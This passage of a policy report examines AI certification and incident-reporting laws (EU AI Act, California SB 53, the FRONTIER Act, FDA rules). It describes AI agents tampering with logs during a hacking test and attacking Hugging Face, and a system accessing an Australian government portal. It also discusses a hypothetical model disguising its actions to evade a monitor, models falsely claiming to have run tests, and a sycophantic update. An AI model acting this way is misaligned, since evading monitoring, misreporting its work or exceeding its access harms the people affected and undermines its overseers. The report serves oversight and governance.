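| Tests with safety filters switched off | To find changes in the model underneath | Filters that the customer cannot remove |

Kaplan's results show why the reasoning setting matters. Filters matter too, because they can hide changes in the model. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 4% of the time and a filter stops nine out of ten of them, so customers see a rate of 0.4%. If the model's own rate doubles to 8%, the rate customers see rises to 0.8%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a certifier would need about 5,850 answers from each version to detect this change with the filter on, but only about 550 with it off. The certifier should test with the filter off to detect such changes, and also with it on because that is the system customers use.

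The FRONTIER Act would give certifiers access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for their work. Developers could impose security rules, but the certifier would have to describe any material restriction in its report. A reader could then see, for example, that a favourable finding came from tests with the filters on. The Ohio bill leaves disclosure rules to each certifier's plan. SB 813 gives designated certifiers no right of access, so they will have to negotiate for it.

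According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to record agent incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation. A certifier could use such a record to check whether a fault that seems new has occurred before.

### The METR investigation as a test of independence

The 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face had unusually good access. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included the agents' raw written reasoning. According to METR, the team was made up of two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research. METR took no payment from OpenAI.

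The work still depended on OpenAI. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which the company provided free. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire audit at their lowest level of assurance. An organisation without free credits might not have been able to afford even the computing.

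Free credits are less worrying than a cash fee in that investigators can spend them only on running models. The credits also did not stop the investigators from publishing damaging findings. But a certifier that expects to need more credits has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Under SB 813, certifiers may accept payment at market rates if it does not depend on the result, and the agency is to consider whether a certifier is operationally independent of the company it assesses. The agency will have to decide whether relying on free credits counts as operational dependence.

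The investigators also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Such a model might misread the transcripts the same way the agents misread their situation. People, or a model from another company, could check for such errors by reading a random sample of the transcripts.

OpenAI's control over the scope limited the investigation's independence more than the funding did. OpenAI set the dates, and its agreement with the investigators excluded the questions of whether its safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the planned remedies were adequate. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the test involved tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,300 transcripts covered only a small part of it. The investigators could explain much of what the agents did, but a certifier deciding whether to renew an approval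 would also need answers to the excluded questions.

A certifier could charge a market-rate fee that covers computing costs and have a regulator approve the scope of its work before starting. The federal bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment after a serious incident, which would make it harder for a developer to exclude awkward questions.

Certifiers need monitoring too. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen one of its access keys and used it for three weeks, spending about $600,000 in free credits from a model developer. METR missed the theft partly because its staff were used to seeing odd error messages during large evaluations. California's agency must consider cybersecurity lapses in its procedures for suspending a certifier.

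## When a crossing must be reported

Most laws do not require a report just because a system has crossed a safety limit. The duty to report usually begins with serious harm or an event listed in the law, so the claims assistant could double its rate of harmful answers without having to be reported. But one wrong answer that leads to a flooded house might be reportable even if the assistant has never exceeded its limit.

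### The main rules compared

In the American texts, a *frontier model* is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table shows the reporting requirements as of October 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Time allowed | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Formally yes, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
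| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days | Yes; the code is voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | A listed "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Since January 2026 |
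| New York RAISE Act | Developer of frontier models | Safety incidents defined much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturer | Death or serious injury that a device may have caused; a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Yes |
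| US order on automated vehicles | Manufacturer or operator | A crash of listed severity with the system in use shortly before or during it | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | 5 days for serious crashes | Yes; amended in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | A listed "critical safety incident" | Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if death or serious injury is imminent | No; a bill |

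Under the code of practice, reporting "without undue delay" means that signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other serious harms. Article 73 usually requires the provider to report, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that a deployer must report if it cannot reach the provider, including when the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

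California's law and the federal bill list different items under the same term. The California entries come from the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Event | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or alters a model's weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | Reportable |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if this causes death or bodily injury | Reportable |
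| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same condition |

### The EU duty and its uncertain start

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73.

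Lawyers and other commentators give different start dates for the reporting duty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general application date in August 2026 has not changed, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the duty's start date. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the Omnibus became law, counted incident reporting among the delayed duties. Article 73 seems to apply already, but it covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so the duty has little practical effect before December 2027.

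If a high-risk system goes on the market before the new rules apply, the Act covers it only after a significant change in its design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore drift for years without coming under the reporting duty, as long as nobody redesigned it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

For systems the Act covers, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The provider must do this under a written plan, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. Drift should show up in this data, but Article 72 does not require the provider to report it to anyone.

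### Harm as the usual trigger

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a provider has to report an incident or malfunction only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. The guidance gives significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples of an incident or malfunction. A malfunction can also be a failure to maintain the performance stated in the technical documentation, which is close to this report's idea of drift from a baseline.

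An indirect link exists if the harm would probably not have happened without the AI system's error, even though a person acted in between. The draft's examples include a doctor who makes a harmful decision after an AI system misreads a scan. The draft limits the duty to report breaches of fundamental rights to those that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity.

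Suppose the claims assistant were a high-risk system, and it wrongly told a customer that her policy did not cover a leak, so she delayed the repair and the house became uninhabitable. Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, or €20,000 for a house that cost €400,000. The provider would probably have to report this one case, even in a normal month, when the assistant gives 240 harmful answers. If the rate of harmful answers rose to 0.9% and no serious harm followed, the provider would have nothing to report under Article 73, even though the assistant would be far over its limit.

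### Rules that can begin with evidence of drift

A few existing reporting duties can apply before anyone is harmed. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to report a suspected risk. US carmakers must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, whether or not anyone has crashed. The FDA's malfunction rule covers a fault that has hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Under the FDA's five-day rule, a manufacturer may also discover the need for urgent action through trend analysis.

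The closest existing precedent is Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious in themselves. Manufacturers must measure the increase against the frequency stated in the device's technical documentation. They have to report it only if it is important enough to affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks.

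A similar rule could work for the claims assistant. At its approved rate, it gives about 240 harmful answers a month, and chance alone would raise that count to 270 or more in only about 3% of months. A count of 270 would therefore be a statistically significant increase, although it is below the limit of 300. The insurer would still have to judge whether the increase mattered enough to report. Testing each month separately would also produce a false alarm about once every three years.

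The FRONTIER Act's seven-day rule for certifiers is also triggered by evidence. So is their duty to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, which the bill gives them 72 hours to do. Both duties concern catastrophic risk, so neither would cover an assistant that had started giving worse insurance advice.

### When a model deceives its developer

California's other three categories require actual harm, but its deception clause does not. A developer must report if all of the following are true:

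- The model used deceptive techniques against the developer.
- It did so to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- The manner of the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The last condition is the hardest to apply. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but it does not give a number for "materially" or specify what the developer should compare the new risk with. The natural comparison is the developer's latest risk assessment.

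Suppose that assessment gave a 0.1% yearly chance that the model would attempt something catastrophic, and assumed that monitoring would stop 99% of attempts. The chance of a catastrophe would be:

0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000

The developer then finds that the model has got past the monitor by disguising its actions. If the developer now expects monitoring to stop only 90% of attempts, the yearly risk rises to 0.01%, or one in 10,000. This is ten times the old figure, but an increase of only 0.009 percentage points. A developer could emphasise either number, and SB 53 does not specify which one matters.

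The risk can rise even when the developer catches the model. Suppose the developer discovers the deception through another log, and so still expects to stop 99% of attempts. But the deception may show that the model is more likely to act against its developer than anyone thought. If the estimated chance of an attempt rises from 0.1% to 1%, the overall risk also rises tenfold.

The result of this comparison depends on the developer's earlier assumptions, so it can reward an unduly optimistic or pessimistic assessment. A developer that had assumed its model was honest would have to report a large increase after the first deception, while one that had expected deception could argue that nothing had changed. A more workable test would be whether the deception defeated a safeguard or disproved an assumption that the latest assessment relied on. An outside certifier could check that against a dated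 document without having to agree on a probability.

The condition is useful because models sometimes claim to have run tests they skipped, and an office that received a report of every such lie would have little time for the dangerous ones. California partly covers cases below the threshold by requiring large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

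The exclusion for evaluations also does not cover every evaluation. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during a hacking test. That test was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply. Even if it did not, OpenAI would have had to judge whether the tampering demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

### When the clock starts

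A 15-day deadline can fall on very different dates depending on when the count starts. In an invented example, an AI system that ranks emergency calls wrongly gives a call low priority on 1 March, and the caller suffers a permanent injury. The provider hears of the injury on 6 March. Its engineers conclude on 10 March that the ranking probably caused the injury, and they confirm this on 2 April.

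| Starting point | Date | Fifteen days later |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 1 March | 16 March |
| The provider learns of the injury | 6 March | 21 March |
| A causal link becomes reasonably likely | 10 March | 25 March |
| The provider confirms the link | 2 April | 17 April |

The European Commission's *Article 73* combines two of these starting points. The provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, which in this example happens on 10 March. In any case, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the serious incident. If the caller had died, the provider would have to report as soon as it suspected a link, and within ten days of becoming aware of the incident.

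Article 73 treats awareness and the causal link as separate matters, which suggests that the 15-day outer limit should start when the provider learns of the injury. But a provider could dispute what "aware" means. A serious incident is by definition one that an AI system has led to, so the provider could claim that it was not aware of one until it suspected the system. The 15 days would then start on 10 March. The provider can avoid this dispute by sending an incomplete first report, which the Act allows.

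SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour period would start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York's legislature used similar wording in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025. This wording is stricter than SB 53's because a company could have those facts before anyone there concluded that an incident had occurred.

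OpenAI concluded on 20 July 2026 that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. If that was when it first had a reasonable belief, a report under the federal bill would have been due by 23 July. An investigator might argue for an earlier date, because OpenAI had missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. In California, the loss of control would have been reportable only if it had caused death or bodily injury. A report would then have been due by 4 August, 15 days after 20 July.

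In the Medicare portal incident of June 2026, an OpenAI system accessed a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI informed the Australian government. The AI laws in the table, however, generally direct reports to European or American authorities. California's list does not cover access to a foreign government's portal unless the access leads to a listed harm or involves the kind of deception described above. Australian law may impose duties of its own.

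A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not limit how long a company takes to discover a crossing. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet the deadline and still notify the affected government months after the crossing.

### Two cases without a clear trigger

The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 came before the EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's law took effect. The table shows what each type of rule would have required if it had applied then. It also covers a case in which a certifier finds that the claims assistant's rate of harmful answers has drifted from 0.4% to 0.6%, with no known serious harm.

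| Type of rule | Sycophantic update | Drift to 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| EU serious-incident rules | Only with serious harm and a likely link to the model | No report |
| California's list | No listed event | No listed event |
| FRONTIER Act | No listed event | No developer report; a certifier's report only if catastrophic risk is affected |
| FDA's malfunction rule | Only if recurrence would probably cause death or serious injury | The same |
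| EU device law's trend rule | Only if OpenAI had a baseline for sycophancy | Probably reportable if the rise affects the balance of benefits and risks |

OpenAI could see within three days that the update was making the model behave badly, but bad behaviour alone would not have triggered any of the harm-based rules. If a user had stopped taking medicine because the model praised the decision, and had been hospitalised as a result, that could meet a harm-based threshold. The Commission's draft counts hospitalisation as serious harm and accepts indirect causes. But OpenAI might never have learned of such a case from the ratings it was watching.

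A trend rule would not have solved the problem either, because OpenAI did not require a sycophancy test for release and so had no baseline from which to measure an increase. Lower thresholds likewise help only if someone measures the behaviour.

A repair as quick as OpenAI's could also conflict with Article 73. Providers of high-risk systems must inform the authorities before investigating an incident in a way that alters the system and could affect later study of its causes. The Commission's draft counts software updates and configuration changes among the alterations to consider. A provider should therefore save the faulty version and its logs, send a brief first report and then make the repair, so that users don't have to wait for a complete investigation.

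In the second case, the assistant has crossed its 0.5% limit, but the certifier may have no authority to notify. The certifier's contract has to fill this gap. It could require the insurer to report the crossing to the certifier within a week, allow the certifier to tell the regulator, and name the people who must decide whether to restrict the assistant. Without these terms, a confidentiality clause might prevent the certifier from warning another insurer that uses the same model.

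### How low the threshold should be

The best argument for a low reporting threshold is that an authority can combine signals that mean little separately. Suppose ten insurers use the same assistant, and each scores 2,000 answers a month. If the true rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.5%, each insurer can expect to find ten a month instead of eight. An unchanged assistant would produce ten or more in about 28% of months, so no single insurer would have good reason to worry. Together, the insurers can expect to find about 100 instead of 80, and an unchanged assistant would produce 100 or more in only about 2% of months.

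Collecting many reports can reveal a problem that a single report might not. NHTSA examined 956 reported crashes in its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In 211 of them, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. A single crash of this kind could look like one driver's mistake, but the pattern pointed to a weakness in how the system kept drivers attentive. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023.

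The Commission's draft guidance lists giving authorities early warning of harmful patterns as one of the aims of Article 73. It also argues for a narrow reading of the reporting duty, because trivial reports would demand attention without requiring action. These aims conflict, since a pattern often consists of events that seemed trivial at first. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that people may also apply a threshold based on seriousness inconsistently.

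Requiring a report for every harmful answer would produce too many reports. The claims assistant would generate about 2,900 a year while performing exactly as approved. Warnings can also arrive late even when the reporting threshold is low. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. *Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports. Roughly 71% arrived within the 30-day limit and 9% arrived after more than six months. Many of the others had missing or invalid dates.

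More reports also do not guarantee that the reports contain the right information. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, studied the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices and judged the existing system inadequate for assessing their safety and effectiveness. A form designed for reporting a broken part or an injured patient is poorly suited to reporting that a model has become slightly less accurate for one group of patients. A report of drift needs to include the baseline, the number of cases checked and the version of the system.

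A duty to report a crossing only once the company knows about it can penalize careful monitoring, and so discourage it. Tesla reported 273 of the 392 crashes in NHTSA's first crash data for driver-assistance systems, which was published in 2022 and covered about ten months. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers, partly because companies differ in how much crash data their cars send back. A carmaker whose cars send back little data can report fewer crashes without being safer.

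A high threshold weakens this incentive because fewer discoveries lead to a report, but does not remove it, since a company can also avoid learning about serious harm. Legal protection for reports can help. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although the firm doubts whether this will always hold in practice. California exempts incident reports from its public records law.

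Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to see whether companies comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, rightly objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, and argues that enforcement therefore depends on the media, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The public will learn something about reported incidents from the anonymised summaries that the Office of Emergency Services must publish annually from January 2027, but these can't show how many incidents companies missed.

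Different kinds of report should probably have different thresholds. Serious harm, loss of control and deception that defeats an important safeguard justify an individual report within days. Smaller changes are better suited to regular totals, like the quarterly counts of complaints and claims that large carmakers already send to NHTSA. For the claims assistant, a quarterly return could list how many answers were scored, how they were chosen, how many were harmful and the approved baseline. A regulator could then pool results from many insurers without reading thousands of separate reports. It could also distinguish an insurer that found no harmful answers among 29,000 from one that had scored only 50.
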